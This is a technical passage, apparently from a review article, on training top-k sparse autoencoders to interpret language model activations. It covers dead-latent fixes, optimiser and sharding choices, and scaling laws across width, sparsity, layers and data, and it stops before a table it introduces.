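The ReLU baseline tends to have many latents with very small values, which add to L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged that pruning these latents after training, which takes little compute, might close some of the gap between ReLU and Gated autoencoders. The same argument applies to top-k. Gao et al. found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and applying a top-k rule afterwards was sometimes better than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same sparsity. Part of top-k's advantage over ReLU may therefore come from discarding weak latents, which does not require training with the top-k rule.

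Later comparisons did not all favour top-k. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, Google DeepMind's JumpReLU autoencoders matched it or did slightly better.

### Testing for shrinkage

Removing the L1 penalty should remove shrinkage, and Gao and colleagues tested this. They ran a trained encoder on an activation vector and recorded which latents were active. They then kept that set and the decoder fixed, and searched for the non-negative latent values that gave the lowest squared error. If the encoder's values had been too low, the new ones would be larger on average.

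For ReLU autoencoders, the values were larger after the procedure, as expected from shrinkage. For top-k autoencoders, the changes were smaller and not consistently up or down. This is good evidence that top-k has no systematic shrinkage, but individual values can still be wrong. In the worked example, the same procedure would lower the values from 3 and 2.6 to 2.25 and 1.25.

Refinement noticeably improved squared error and downstream loss for both top-k and ReLU. A top-k encoder therefore does not find the best activation values even for the latents it has chosen, which is another example of the amortisation gap.

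After refinement, ReLU autoencoders were still worse than top-k ones. Since both now had the best possible values for their active latents, the remaining gap must come from the dictionary or from which latents are active. Rajamanoharan et al. had reached a similar conclusion about Gated autoencoders after rescaling the latents of an L1-trained autoencoder.

A related experiment from the same group helps to separate the two explanations, though it covers only Gated and ReLU autoencoders. They discarded the trained encoders and used gradient pursuit, an iterative algorithm, to choose latents from each dictionary and set their values. Gated dictionaries still had a small advantage at most sparsity levels, but most of the difference between the designs disappeared when they compared the best dictionary of each kind. The best ReLU dictionary came from an autoencoder with about 99 active latents,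 and the best Gated one from an autoencoder with about 20. Strong L1 penalties seem to harm the dictionary itself, so a weakly penalised ReLU autoencoder can learn good directions even if its encoder uses too many of them at once.

### Overfitting to k

An experimenter can change k after training, since it is a setting in the activation function. A single autoencoder that worked well at every value of k would be convenient. Gao et al. call this property a progressive code, a term from image compression, where a partly transmitted file already gives a usable picture. For an autoencoder, it means that adding latents from largest to smallest should keep improving the reconstruction.

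Gao et al. trained autoencoders with one value of k and tested them with another, k′. Reconstruction error fell steadily as k′ rose to k, and continued to fall slightly beyond it. Makhzani and Frey had seen a similar benefit from using a few more latents. At higher values of k′, the error became substantially worse, although downstream loss worsened less. Gao et al. described this as a kind of overfitting to k.

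The worked example shows how it can happen. Suppose that training has brought the scores of latents 1 and 3 to 2.25 and 1.25, while latent 2 still has its original score of 1. The squared error then depends on k′ as follows:

| Latents used (k′) | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 10 |
| 1 | (2.25, 0) | 1.56 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 1 |

The third latent adds error to an otherwise perfect reconstruction. During training, its score never contributed to the output on this input, so no gradient corrected it. In a real autoencoder, thousands of latents below the cut-off have positive scores like this, many of them because their directions overlap with the active ones.

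The remedy is to train at two values of k together. The Multi-TopK loss adds a second reconstruction error, computed with four times as many latents:

    loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

For k = 32, the autoencoder is also trained to reconstruct the input with its 128 largest latents, and this loss has one eighth the weight of the ordinary loss. The latents ranked 33rd to 128th now receive gradients, so training can correct their values. Gao et al. found that this was enough to give a progressive code at every k′ they tested, though the error at k itself was slightly higher than with the ordinary loss alone.

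Multi-TopK also let a fixed threshold replace the top-k rule at test time, so that the number of active latents could vary between tokens. After ordinary top-k training, a fixed threshold did as well as the top-k rule only when it kept the average L0 below k. After Multi-TopK training, the two did almost equally well across the range of L0.

On the Alignment Forum, a reader asked why a progressive code over all the latents would be desirable, given that negative scores should not carry useful information. The reply was that one autoencoder would then work for any k, which helps because nobody knows exactly how to set k. The ICLR 2025 version of the paper does not include the experiment.

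*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the term "progressive" in a stricter sense, requiring a coder to reconstruct well from the first G latents in the dictionary, for any G. The order of the latents is the same for all inputs, so keeping only the first G gives a smaller dictionary. In Gao et al. (2024), the order depends on the token, and using fewer latents leaves the dictionary the same size.

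### Exactly k latents for every token

The first limitation Gao and colleagues listed was that the top-k activation function makes every token use exactly k latents, which they thought was probably not optimal. They would have preferred to fix only the average number of latents and let the number vary from token to token.

A fixed k can force the rule to keep latents that an input doesn't need. For the input (0.6, 0.8), latent 3 alone gives a perfect reconstruction, with a value of 1. With k = 2, the rule must also keep latent 2, whose score is 0.8, and this raises the squared error from zero to 0.64. Training can reduce such errors by lowering the unwanted score, but the latent remains active, and anyone interpreting the code has to account for it. When an activation vector contains more than k features, the rule has to leave some of them out.

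The fixed budget seems to affect reconstruction in practice. Tokens later in a passage had higher reconstruction errors than earlier ones, even though the passages were only 64 tokens long. Gao et al. hypothesized that the residual stream holds more features once the model has read more text. If so, a budget that suits the start of a passage is too small for the end.

Of the two most frequently active latents in the GPT-2 small autoencoders, one was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active towards the end of the passage, while the other was active on about 35% and became more active towards the beginning. Both looked as though they should have been active more often, at lower values, and Gao et al. thought the top-k rule was probably cutting those values off. The rule keeps only the strongest signals on each token, so it suits a latent that tracks position gradually poorly. *BatchTopK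 Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2024) later relaxed the rule by applying the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens.

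## Training up to 16 million latents

Top-k autoencoders have no sparsity penalty to tune, but very large dictionaries are still hard to train because most of their latents may die and the matrix products require a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues address both problems with a recipe for preparing the activation vectors, keeping latents alive, setting the optimiser and dividing the work among hundreds of processors.

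### Preparing the activation vectors

Each autoencoder works at a single point in the residual stream. The OpenAI group chose layer 8 of GPT-2 small, three quarters of the way through the network, and a point five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a point late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Early autoencoders for GPT-2 small's last layer were qualitatively worse than those for layer 8. Autoencoders for earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge, but the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between locations.

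The group conceded that their 64-token passages may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They took each activation vector after layer normalisation, because later parts of the model read the residual stream in that form. They then subtracted the average of the vector's entries from each entry and scaled the result to length 1.

The scaling makes every token count equally in the squared error. Without it, the first token of a passage would count far more, because its activation vector is usually more than ten times as long as the others. At the same relative error, a vector ten times as long contributes a hundred times as much squared error, so the first token of a 64-token passage would account for about 60% of the total (100 parts out of 163).

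The offset b_pre removes the average vector across tokens, which subtracting the average of each vector's own entries does not do. It starts at the geometric median of a sample of activation vectors, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

### Why latents die

Since only the selected latents receive gradients, even a live latent in a wide dictionary gets little training. With 2 million latents and k = 32, the average latent is active on one token in about 65,000. At this size on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died when Gao and colleagues did nothing to prevent it. Latents also die in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues cite one from Anthropic in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents raise the reconstruction error, and they waste compute because the encoder still calculates their scores on every token.

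Many latents may be dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou explain why in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. Let μ be the average activation vector and w a latent's encoder direction. If b_pre starts at zero, the latent's score has two parts:

    w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first part is the same for every token. If it is large compared with the second, the latents that happen to point along μ always have the highest scores, and the others never reach the top k. The balance depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For large γ, the share of random latents that never enter the top k in 100,000 samples is approximately

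    Φ(t − 4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability k/n. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is about 2.42. AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, has a γ of about 15, for which the formula gives 98%. The measured share at initialisation was also 98%, and subtracting μ from the data reduced it to under 5%.

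Dead latents are easier to avoid in language models. GPT-2 has a γ below 1, and Simon's group could train top-k autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried. The OpenAI recipe also gives some protection because it starts b_pre at the geometric median, which is usually close to the average. Starting b_pre at zero removes this protection, which matters most for models with a large γ.

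### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

The first of the two main fixes is to start each latent's encoder and decoder in the same random direction, which adds no compute. When Gao and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small with 131,072 latents and k = 32, it substantially lowered the reconstruction error.

The gradient with respect to a latent's value, 2d · (x̂ − x), suggests why matching the encoder and decoder directions helps. If a latent's decoder direction d is unrelated to its encoder direction, the latent adds a vector almost perpendicular to the input when it activates, so d · x is near zero while d · x̂ includes the latent's own value. The gradient is then usually positive, and training lowers the latent's score until it drops out of the top k. If the directions match, a high score means that the input has a large component along d, so the latent is useful from the first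 step.

The group also scaled the encoder so that the first reconstructions would have the same magnitude as the inputs. This had no effect when the encoder and decoder directions matched and was slightly harmful when they did not. Anthropic's interpretability team began matching these directions at about the same time.

### AuxK: training dead latents on the error

The second cure gives dead latents a gradient of their own. AuxK, an auxiliary loss similar to an earlier Anthropic method called ghost grads, adds four operations to a training step:

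1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not activated in the last 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the ordinary reconstruction x̂ and its error, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the 512 dead latents with the highest scores and decode them to get ê, an estimate of the error.
4. Add the squared error of that estimate to the loss, with a weight of 1/32:

       loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖e − ê‖² / 32

The encoder still receives x rather than e. A dead latent therefore learns to detect inputs that the live latents reconstruct badly, and its decoder direction moves towards what they leave out. Once its score is high enough to enter the ordinary top k, it counts as alive again and the main loss trains it.

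AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute, because the step that takes the most compute is calculating the scores, which the main loss needs anyway. The exact settings matter little. Gao and colleagues set the number of dead latents AuxK uses to a power of two near half the dimension of the activation vector. They normalised the auxiliary error separately for each token, since the size of e changes during training. At large scale the auxiliary loss was very occasionally NaN ("not a number"), and they set it to zero on those steps to avoid ruining the run.

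The group tested the two cures on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and k = 32. Most of the reduction in dead latents came from combining AuxK with the matching directions. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply at first, then generally fell for the rest of training. The group also noticed, but did not test systematically, that lowering the learning rate reduced the number further.

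AuxK works less well outside language models. Simon and colleagues found that it helps latents recover faster if their scores are positive but too low for the top k. It does not help latents whose scores are negative on every input, which recover only as b_pre slowly moves towards μ. In the worst cases, more than 75% of latents stayed dead even with AuxK.

Dead latents also recover more slowly when k is low, as one would expect, since the average latent is active on only k/n of the inputs. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that sparser autoencoders took much longer to clear their dead latents, especially when there were many.

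A latent can also count as alive while learning very little, since a single activation in 10 million tokens is enough. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on synthetic data, found dead latents at an average L0 of 15 despite an auxiliary loss. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, were the worst affected. Most of these latents activated occasionally, but less than once per window, which suggests that training had settled into a poor solution. A good dictionary therefore needs a low count of dead latents, but one can tell little from that count about what the live ones have learned.

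### Optimiser settings

These are the settings that Gao and colleagues used for most of their top-k autoencoders:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 |
| Adam's ε | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, lower in some of the largest runs |
| Learning rate | Constant, extrapolated from smaller autoencoders |
| Batch size | 131,072 tokens |
| Decoder directions | Rescaled to length 1 after every step |
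| Gradient clipping | For GPT-4 only |
| Weight averaging | Exponential moving average, coefficient 0.999 |

The group set Adam's ε 16 times smaller than the common default of 10⁻⁸. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus ε, so the step size normally does not depend on the gradient's scale. This fails when gradients are so small that ε dominates the sum. Sparse autoencoders are prone to this because each gradient is averaged over the whole batch. With 2 million latents and k = 32, a typical latent is active on only two of the 131,072 tokens in a batch, and the other tokens contribute nothing to its average. Reducing ε below the group's value brought no significant benefit.

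Keeping the decoder directions at length 1 also interferes with Adam. The part of the gradient that points along a decoder direction can only change its length, and the rescaling cancels that change. But that part would still enter Adam's running averages and affect later steps, so the group removed it before each update.

Earlier work had used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Much larger batches allow many more processors to work in parallel, and on GPT-2 small, autoencoders trained with different batch sizes converged to the same error with suitable settings. Batch size did matter for runs that aimed for the lowest error on a fixed compute budget and stopped before convergence. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, also affected these runs but not the error at convergence. The GPT-4 autoencoders needed it to avoid diverging at higher learning rates.

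The largest learning rate that still converged fell in proportion to 1/√n, so a dictionary with four times as many latents needs half the rate. Several schedules that lowered the rate during training did not consistently reduce the number of training tokens needed. Averaging the weights over roughly the last thousand steps allowed slightly higher learning rates.

### Computing only what the top-k rule keeps

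An ordinary implementation performs six large matrix products in each training step. Each product takes about n × d multiplications per token, where d is the dimension of the activation vector. Most of these multiplications are by zero, because only k latents are active.

| Product | Ordinary cost per token | Cost using sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder scores | nd | nd |
| Reconstruction | nd | kd |
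| Gradient of the latent values | nd | kd |
| Gradient of the decoder weights | nd | kd |
| Gradient of the encoder weights | nd | kd |
| Gradient of b_pre through the encoder | nd | one nd product per batch |

With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small and k = 32, nd is about 100 million and kd is about 25,000. Five of the six products therefore take almost no compute. The first still takes the full amount because the encoder has to score every latent to find the k largest, so the gain is at most about sixfold.

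Gao and colleagues wrote two main GPU routines (kernels) for the sparse products. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, and the other multiplies two dense matrices but calculates only the entries that the active latents need. Because the offset b_pre is the same for every token, they summed the gradients over the batch first and multiplied by the encoder weights once. They also stored the entries of each decoder direction next to each other in memory. A naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest sizes.

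The encoder's scores also take up much of the memory. With 16 million latents, a batch of 131,072 tokens produces about 2 trillion scores, and storing them all at once at two bytes each would take more than 4 terabytes. The group therefore split the largest dictionary into 512 parts of about 32,000 latents, each on a different processor.

The top-k rule makes this harder than an ordinary split, because the k largest scores for a token could be in any of the parts. Each processor scores its own latents, then exchanges its highest scores with the others to determine which of its latents are in the global top k. To limit the traffic, the researchers capped what each part could send at twice its average share. If one part holds more of the top latents than that, some are presumably dropped, so the selection can occasionally differ from the exact top k.

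Pipeline parallelism and fully sharded data parallelism, two common ways of dividing a large language model, depend on the model having many layers. An autoencoder has only two layers, so the group could not use either method. Large batches also helped here by reducing the share of time that the processors spent communicating.

The encoder's compute still grows in proportion to the width. Gao and colleagues suggested that a mixture-of-experts design could avoid this by sending each input to only part of the dictionary.

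### The GPT-4 run

The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, or about 305,000 steps at the usual batch size. At the end of training, 7% of the latents were dead, which left about 15 million alive. In Anthropic's larger dictionary, 12 million of the 34 million latents had been alive. The comparison is loose because the two autoencoders differed in language model, training data and activation function as well as in their treatment of dead latents. Still, the result shows that a dictionary of 16 million latents can keep most of them alive.

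The OpenAI group did not have enough compute to train this autoencoder to convergence, so they left it out of the series of converged autoencoders used for one of their scaling laws. More training would probably have lowered its reconstruction error. It might also have further reduced the share of dead latents, as generally happened late in training on GPT-2 small.

### What OpenAI released

On 6 June 2024, OpenAI published the paper, its code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and announced them in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). It did not release the GPT-4 autoencoder, so outsiders cannot run it on new text, but they can browse its latents in an online visualiser that shows passages that activate each one.

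The code repository, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, has an MIT licence and includes the training script. Its autoencoders cover five locations in a GPT-2 layer: the MLP neurons, the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and the residual stream after each block. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024) lets anyone search the latents online, for autoencoders with widths of about 32,000 and 128,000. Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* offers some of the autoencoders in a format converted for SAELens, a popular open library for training and running sparse autoencoders.

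Reconstruction errors are comparable only if they are calculated with the same formula. The example in OpenAI's repository divides the squared error by the squared length of the input, whereas the paper's normalised MSE divides by the error of predicting the average vector. The repository's figure will usually be lower, because an input's squared length includes the contribution of the average vector.

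### How open libraries have changed the recipe

The library closest to the original comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes it as roughly following Gao's recipe. It uses the top-k rule and sets the learning rate by the 1/√n law, and EleutherAI has no plans to add an L1 penalty. It parallelizes training differently because its users usually want moderately sized autoencoders for many layers rather than one enormous dictionary. It can place the autoencoders for different layers on different GPUs, which avoids the search for a global top k. In EleutherAI's example, eight GPUs train an autoencoder for every second layer of Llama 3 8B, and each GPU uses at most 48 GB of memory. The library also offers Makhzani and Frey's gradual reduction of k as an experimental option.

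*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's guide to SAELens, labels top-k a "legacy architecture" and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU instead. After training, SAELens saves a BatchTopK autoencoder as a JumpReLU one with fixed thresholds, so that a latent's activity on one text does not depend on the other texts in the batch. The guide's sample run trains a small L1-penalised autoencoder on batches of 4,096 tokens and lowers the learning rate over the last fifth of training. According to the guide, a single A100 GPU can typically train a decent autoencoder for a real language model in hours. At that scale there is little need for huge batches or sharding.

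Researchers have kept AuxK through this change but often adjust it. *BatchTopK* used 512 dead latents and a weight of 1/32, as OpenAI had, but counted a latent as dead after only five batches. That is reasonable for a small dictionary, because with 12,288 latents and k = 32, the average latent is active on one token in 384. In a dictionary of millions, the same rule could mark many latents as dead that work properly but rarely activate. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the auxiliary loss a weight of 0.1, about three times the original.

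Some versions change the target of the auxiliary loss. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia-70M and periodically added an auxiliary loss. In their formula, the dead latents reconstruct the whole activation vector instead of the error. The dead latents still receive a gradient, but they are no longer trained specifically on what the live latents miss.

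Sources agree less about initialisation. OpenMOSS's guide *Train SAEs* calls it often crucial and recommends searching for the encoder and decoder scale that gives the lowest initial error. Gao's group had found that a similar scale adjustment made no difference once the directions matched. Stevens, who wrote the short PyTorch implementation of the top-k rule, uses Kaiming initialisation, a standard method for neural networks. That may be enough for a small autoencoder on well-centred activations, but the 90% death rate at 2 million latents is a reason not to assume it will work for a very wide one.

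## Scaling laws for width, sparsity, compute and data

An autoencoder with 16 million latents is too expensive to design by trial and error, so researchers use smaller runs to estimate what error to expect, how much text to use and which learning rate will work. The estimates come from scaling laws, formulas that relate the final error to the resources used and are fitted to many training runs. Most are power laws, in which each doubling of a resource cuts the error by the same percentage.

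Gao and colleagues fitted scaling laws for normalised MSE as a function of compute, of width, and of width and k together. In 2026, one group tested these ideas across the layers of other language models, and another tested them with limited amounts of distinct data.

### Error against compute

For each compute budget, the OpenAI group looked for the lowest error it could reach, whether or not training had converged. The method comes from language model pretraining, and Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had already applied it to sparse autoencoders in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*. Lindsey and colleagues scored each run by a particular balance of reconstruction and sparsity, while Gao's group held sparsity fixed and scored reconstruction alone. For GPT-4 the result was

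    L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At C = 10⁻⁷ the formula gives an error of 0.31, and at C = 10⁻⁵ it gives 0.24. The exponent is small, so progress is slow. Ten times as much compute removes 18% of the error above 0.09, and halving that part takes about 3,800 times as much. The smallest autoencoders did not fit the trend.

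Gao and colleagues called training to the lowest reconstruction error for a given amount of compute "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. Minimizing prediction loss this way makes sense for a language model, because people use its predictions. An autoencoder is useful for its latents, and hardly anyone needs its reconstructions, since the original activation vectors are available. A lower error at a greater width does not show that the latents are better, because a wider dictionary's code can hold more information, which makes reconstruction easier. Naming 32 latents out of 131,072 takes about 426 bits, and naming 32 out of 16.8 million takes about 650.

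### Training to convergence

The alternative is to train each autoencoder until its error has almost stopped falling and then compare the final errors. This gives a second law, L(N), which describes the lowest reconstruction error the training method can reach at each width, regardless of compute. Dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on the width and the learning rate.

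The number of tokens needed to reach convergence grew roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the autoencoder's width. Doubling the width therefore takes about one and a half times as many tokens. It also doubles the encoder's compute per token, so total compute roughly triples. The largest workable learning rate falls as 1/√n. The best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget.

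The token law can't hold at every width. The average latent is active on k/n of the tokens, so if the token count grows as n^0.65, the number of times each latent activates shrinks as n^(−0.35). That number would fall by more than four fifths between 131,072 and 16.8 million latents. At a large enough width, a latent would have almost no examples to learn from, so the exponent must eventually rise to nearly 1.

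In practice the group would choose a token budget between the two targets. Training to convergence gives a cleaner comparison of widths, but the last small gains in error use a lot of compute.

### The joint law for width and k

The third law predicts the error at convergence from n and k together:

    L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

For GPT-4 the fitted constants were α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term is the reducible error, which falls as the dictionary widens. The second depends only on k and is the limit that the error approaches at very large widths.

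For n = 131,072 and k = 32, ln n is 11.78 and ln k is 3.47. The first exponent is −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, which gives a reducible error of 0.220. The second is −1.320 − 0.295 = −1.615, which gives a floor of 0.199. The predicted error is the sum, about 0.42. With the same n and k = 128, the reducible error is 0.159 and the floor is 0.177, so the predicted error is about 0.34.

At a fixed k, the reducible error is a power law in the width n with exponent −(0.017 + 0.042 ln k). The exponent is −0.16 at k = 32 and −0.22 at k = 128, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. Doubling the width cuts the reducible error by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128. The floor doesn't change, so at k = 32 the total error falls by less than 6%, from 0.419 to 0.395.

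| Width n | Reducible error, k = 32 | Total, k = 32 | Reducible error, k = 128 | Total, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.308 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.428 |
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.419 | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.054 | 0.231 |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the 16-million-latent autoencoder did not reach convergence. Rounding in the published constants alone can shift the reducible part at n = 131,072 and k = 32 by up to 5%.

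Raising k from 32 to 128 at 131,072 latents lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.34. According to the law, the dictionary would need to be about 19 times as wide, or 2.4 million latents, to get the same reduction with k still at 32. Raising k takes far less compute, but anyone interpreting the code then has four times as many active latents per token to account for.

The formula applies only when k is small compared with the dimension of the activation vector, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that dimension. On GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, the trends no longer held by k = 512.

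### Error that extra width barely reduces

Both L(C) and L(N) fitted the data substantially better with a constant term, which acts as a floor on the error. A language model's loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable, but an autoencoder receives the vector it has to reproduce, and an arbitrarily wide one could act as a lookup table. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had therefore expected the error to fall towards zero.

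Their tentative explanation is that activation vectors mix components with different amounts of structure. Some consist of a few recurring directions, which a dictionary can learn, while others may be close to random noise, in which nothing recurs. Extra latents help with noise only because some happen to point a little closer to a given input.

Random Gaussian vectors are an extreme case because they have no structure for an autoencoder to learn. When autoencoders with k = 32 were trained on such vectors with 768 dimensions, the error fell with dictionary width n as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for activations from GPT-2 small, which have the same dimension. At these rates, making the dictionary a thousand times as wide reduces the error by 24% for the Gaussian vectors and by 83% for the activations. If an activation vector contained both structure and noise, the error from the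 structured part would shrink quickly while the error from the noise would hardly change, so the curve would flatten as if it were approaching a floor.

The experiment shows that noise could produce the flattening, but not that real activations contain such noise. It also suggests that "irreducible" is too strong, because even the error on pure noise kept falling slowly.

The fitted error floors are uncertain. Both laws describe GPT-4, but the floor is 0.09 in the compute law, while in the joint law it is 0.20 for k = 32 and still 0.16 for k = 512. At least one of these floors must be wrong, because no amount of compute should take the error below what a converged autoencoder of unlimited width can reach. Each floor is an extrapolation well beyond the widths that anyone trained, so neither is good evidence of how much of GPT-4's activity a sparse code cannot reconstruct.

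### Larger models need wider dictionaries

The OpenAI group also trained autoencoders on a series of smaller models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With k fixed at 32, autoencoders for larger models in the series needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew.

One likely reason is that larger models represent more features. Gao and colleagues hypothesized at the outset that a model as broadly capable as GPT-4 would need a very large number of them. Larger models may also have more features present on each token, in which case 32 latents cover a smaller share of them. More width would only partly solve that problem, and a larger k would address it more directly. An experiment with k fixed can't separate the two explanations.

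### From one layer to 68

Gao and colleagues fitted the joint law at only one point, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They had reason to expect different results at other depths, because in GPT-2 small the reconstruction error rose through most of the network and dropped at the end.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) made the first comparison of scaling laws across layers. They fitted the laws to 844 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection for the Gemma 2 models, covering all 26 layers of the 2-billion-parameter model and all 42 layers of the 9-billion-parameter one. These autoencoders use JumpReLU, so the study also tests whether the form of the law holds for a different design.

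Most Gemma Scope layers share only two widths (about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smaller model, 16,000 and 128,000 for the larger), which is too few to determine an error floor. The group therefore fitted, at every layer, a version of the law without a floor, and used its exponent to measure how fast the error fell with width at an L0 of 50. The exponent varied a lot with depth, starting high, dropping in the middle layers and peaking again about five sixths of the way through the model.

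The proposed explanation is based on the geometry of a layer's activation vectors, which may lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, inside the much larger activation space. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two because you can move along it in two independent directions, and it is curved because it bends away from any flat plane that touches it. Zaher and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension, curvature and two related measures from 50,000 activation vectors per layer, and measured reconstruction error on separate text.

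Curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent, accounting for 98% of the variance between layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger one. Intrinsic dimension accounted for 88% and 81%. Layers with more curvature gained less from extra width.

Neighbouring layers are similar, so almost any quantity that changes smoothly with depth could appear to predict the exponent. To test for this, the group held out blocks of consecutive layers, fitted the formulas without those blocks or the layers next to them, and predicted the exponents in each block. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together predicted 83% of the variance in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. No formula based on depth alone exceeded 18%, and most did worse than guessing the average. A formula fitted to the smaller model's layers also worked well on the larger model's, and vice versa. This is strong evidence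 of a regular relationship within the Gemma 2 family, but the test included no other families.

The meaning of the exponent is less clear. Three layers in each model had enough widths to fit a floor as well. In the smaller model, the exponent fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 across the three layers as curvature rose, but it stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when a floor was included. The layers differed mainly in the height of their floors, and leaving a high floor out of the formula makes the fitted exponent smaller. Across all six layers, the order of the floors matched the order of both curvature and intrinsic dimension.

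This result also weakens an apparent agreement between Gemma and GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues report that the Gemma exponents 83% of the way through the models are within about 0.03 of GPT-4's exponent, which is 0.18 at k = 50. But the GPT-4 exponent comes from a formula with a floor, and these Gemma exponents come from one without. With a floor, the exponents for the smaller Gemma model are about twice as large as GPT-4's. This comparison is rough because those exponents come from a different kind of autoencoder and from layers about 20%, 48% and 76% of the way through, but it gives little support for a universal exponent.

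The widest Gemma Scope autoencoders may also be undertrained. They have a million latents and were trained on 16 billion tokens, while those with up to about 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion. If 4 billion tokens were enough for convergence at 16,000 latents, the widest autoencoders needed about 60 billion under the n^0.65 law. Too little training at large widths would flatten the curve and could raise the fitted floor.

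### Varying dimension and curvature separately

In the Gemma models, intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so no analysis of those layers can fully separate their effects. Zaher and colleagues therefore built 150 artificial manifolds in a space of 128 dimensions. Each began as a flat surface with an intrinsic dimension between 4 and 16. They bent all but 13 of the surfaces by adding randomly oriented cosine waves, whose size controlled the curvature. They then trained top-k autoencoders on each manifold with k = 32 and widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule at every width.

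| Share of variance explained by | Rate at which error fell with width | Error at the largest width |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature alone | 9% | 51% |
| Both | 90% | 76% |

Intrinsic dimension therefore mostly determined how quickly error fell as width increased, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The autoencoders reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002.

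The figures in the table cover the 113 curved manifolds with an intrinsic dimension of at least 7. This cut-off follows from the proposed mechanism. Any k latents span a flat region of at most k dimensions. Near a given point, a d-dimensional surface extends in d directions and can bend in up to d(d + 1)/2 more. For d = 6, the total is at most 27 directions, which 32 active latents can cover. For d = 7, it is up to 35, so some of the bending can lie outside their span. The group estimates that the six Gemma layers with fitted floors have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 26, where the bending could need well over 100 directions.

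The argument explains why curved data is hard to reconstruct, but it doesn't show that some error must remain at every width. With an unlimited dictionary, every point on the surface could have its own direction, and one active latent would be enough to reconstruct it. The group therefore draws a narrower main conclusion, that the residual grows with curvature and that extra width reduces it only slowly over the widths people can train.

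Curvature, rather than noise, could explain the remaining error. Under the noise hypothesis, this error is the least organised part of the activation vector, but if curvature causes it, it may be highly organised and only hard to express as a sum of a few fixed directions. Ignoring it would then be much riskier for someone who wants to understand the model.

### Distinct and repeated activations

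The scaling laws for GPT-4 count training tokens without distinguishing new tokens from repeated ones. This matters because researchers often compute activation vectors once, store them, and reuse them to train several autoencoders. One vector from Llama-3.1-8B takes 8 kilobytes, so 1.28 billion of them take about 9.5 terabytes.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) studied how much of this storage is necessary in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using eight amounts of distinct data for each combination of four widths and three training budgets. The amounts ranged from enough data for every training example to be new down to a small set that the autoencoder saw 128 times. Most runs used BatchTopK with an average of 32 active latents. They measured explained variance, which is 1 minus the normalised MSE.

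Repeating a very small set of vectors lowered explained variance compared with using only distinct ones. With 16,000 latents and a budget of 128 million examples, it was 0.580 with 1 million distinct vectors and 0.639 when all the vectors were distinct. But the gains from more distinct data soon levelled off. The next table gives the smallest set of distinct vectors that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance for the same width and budget, with the reduction in storage in brackets.

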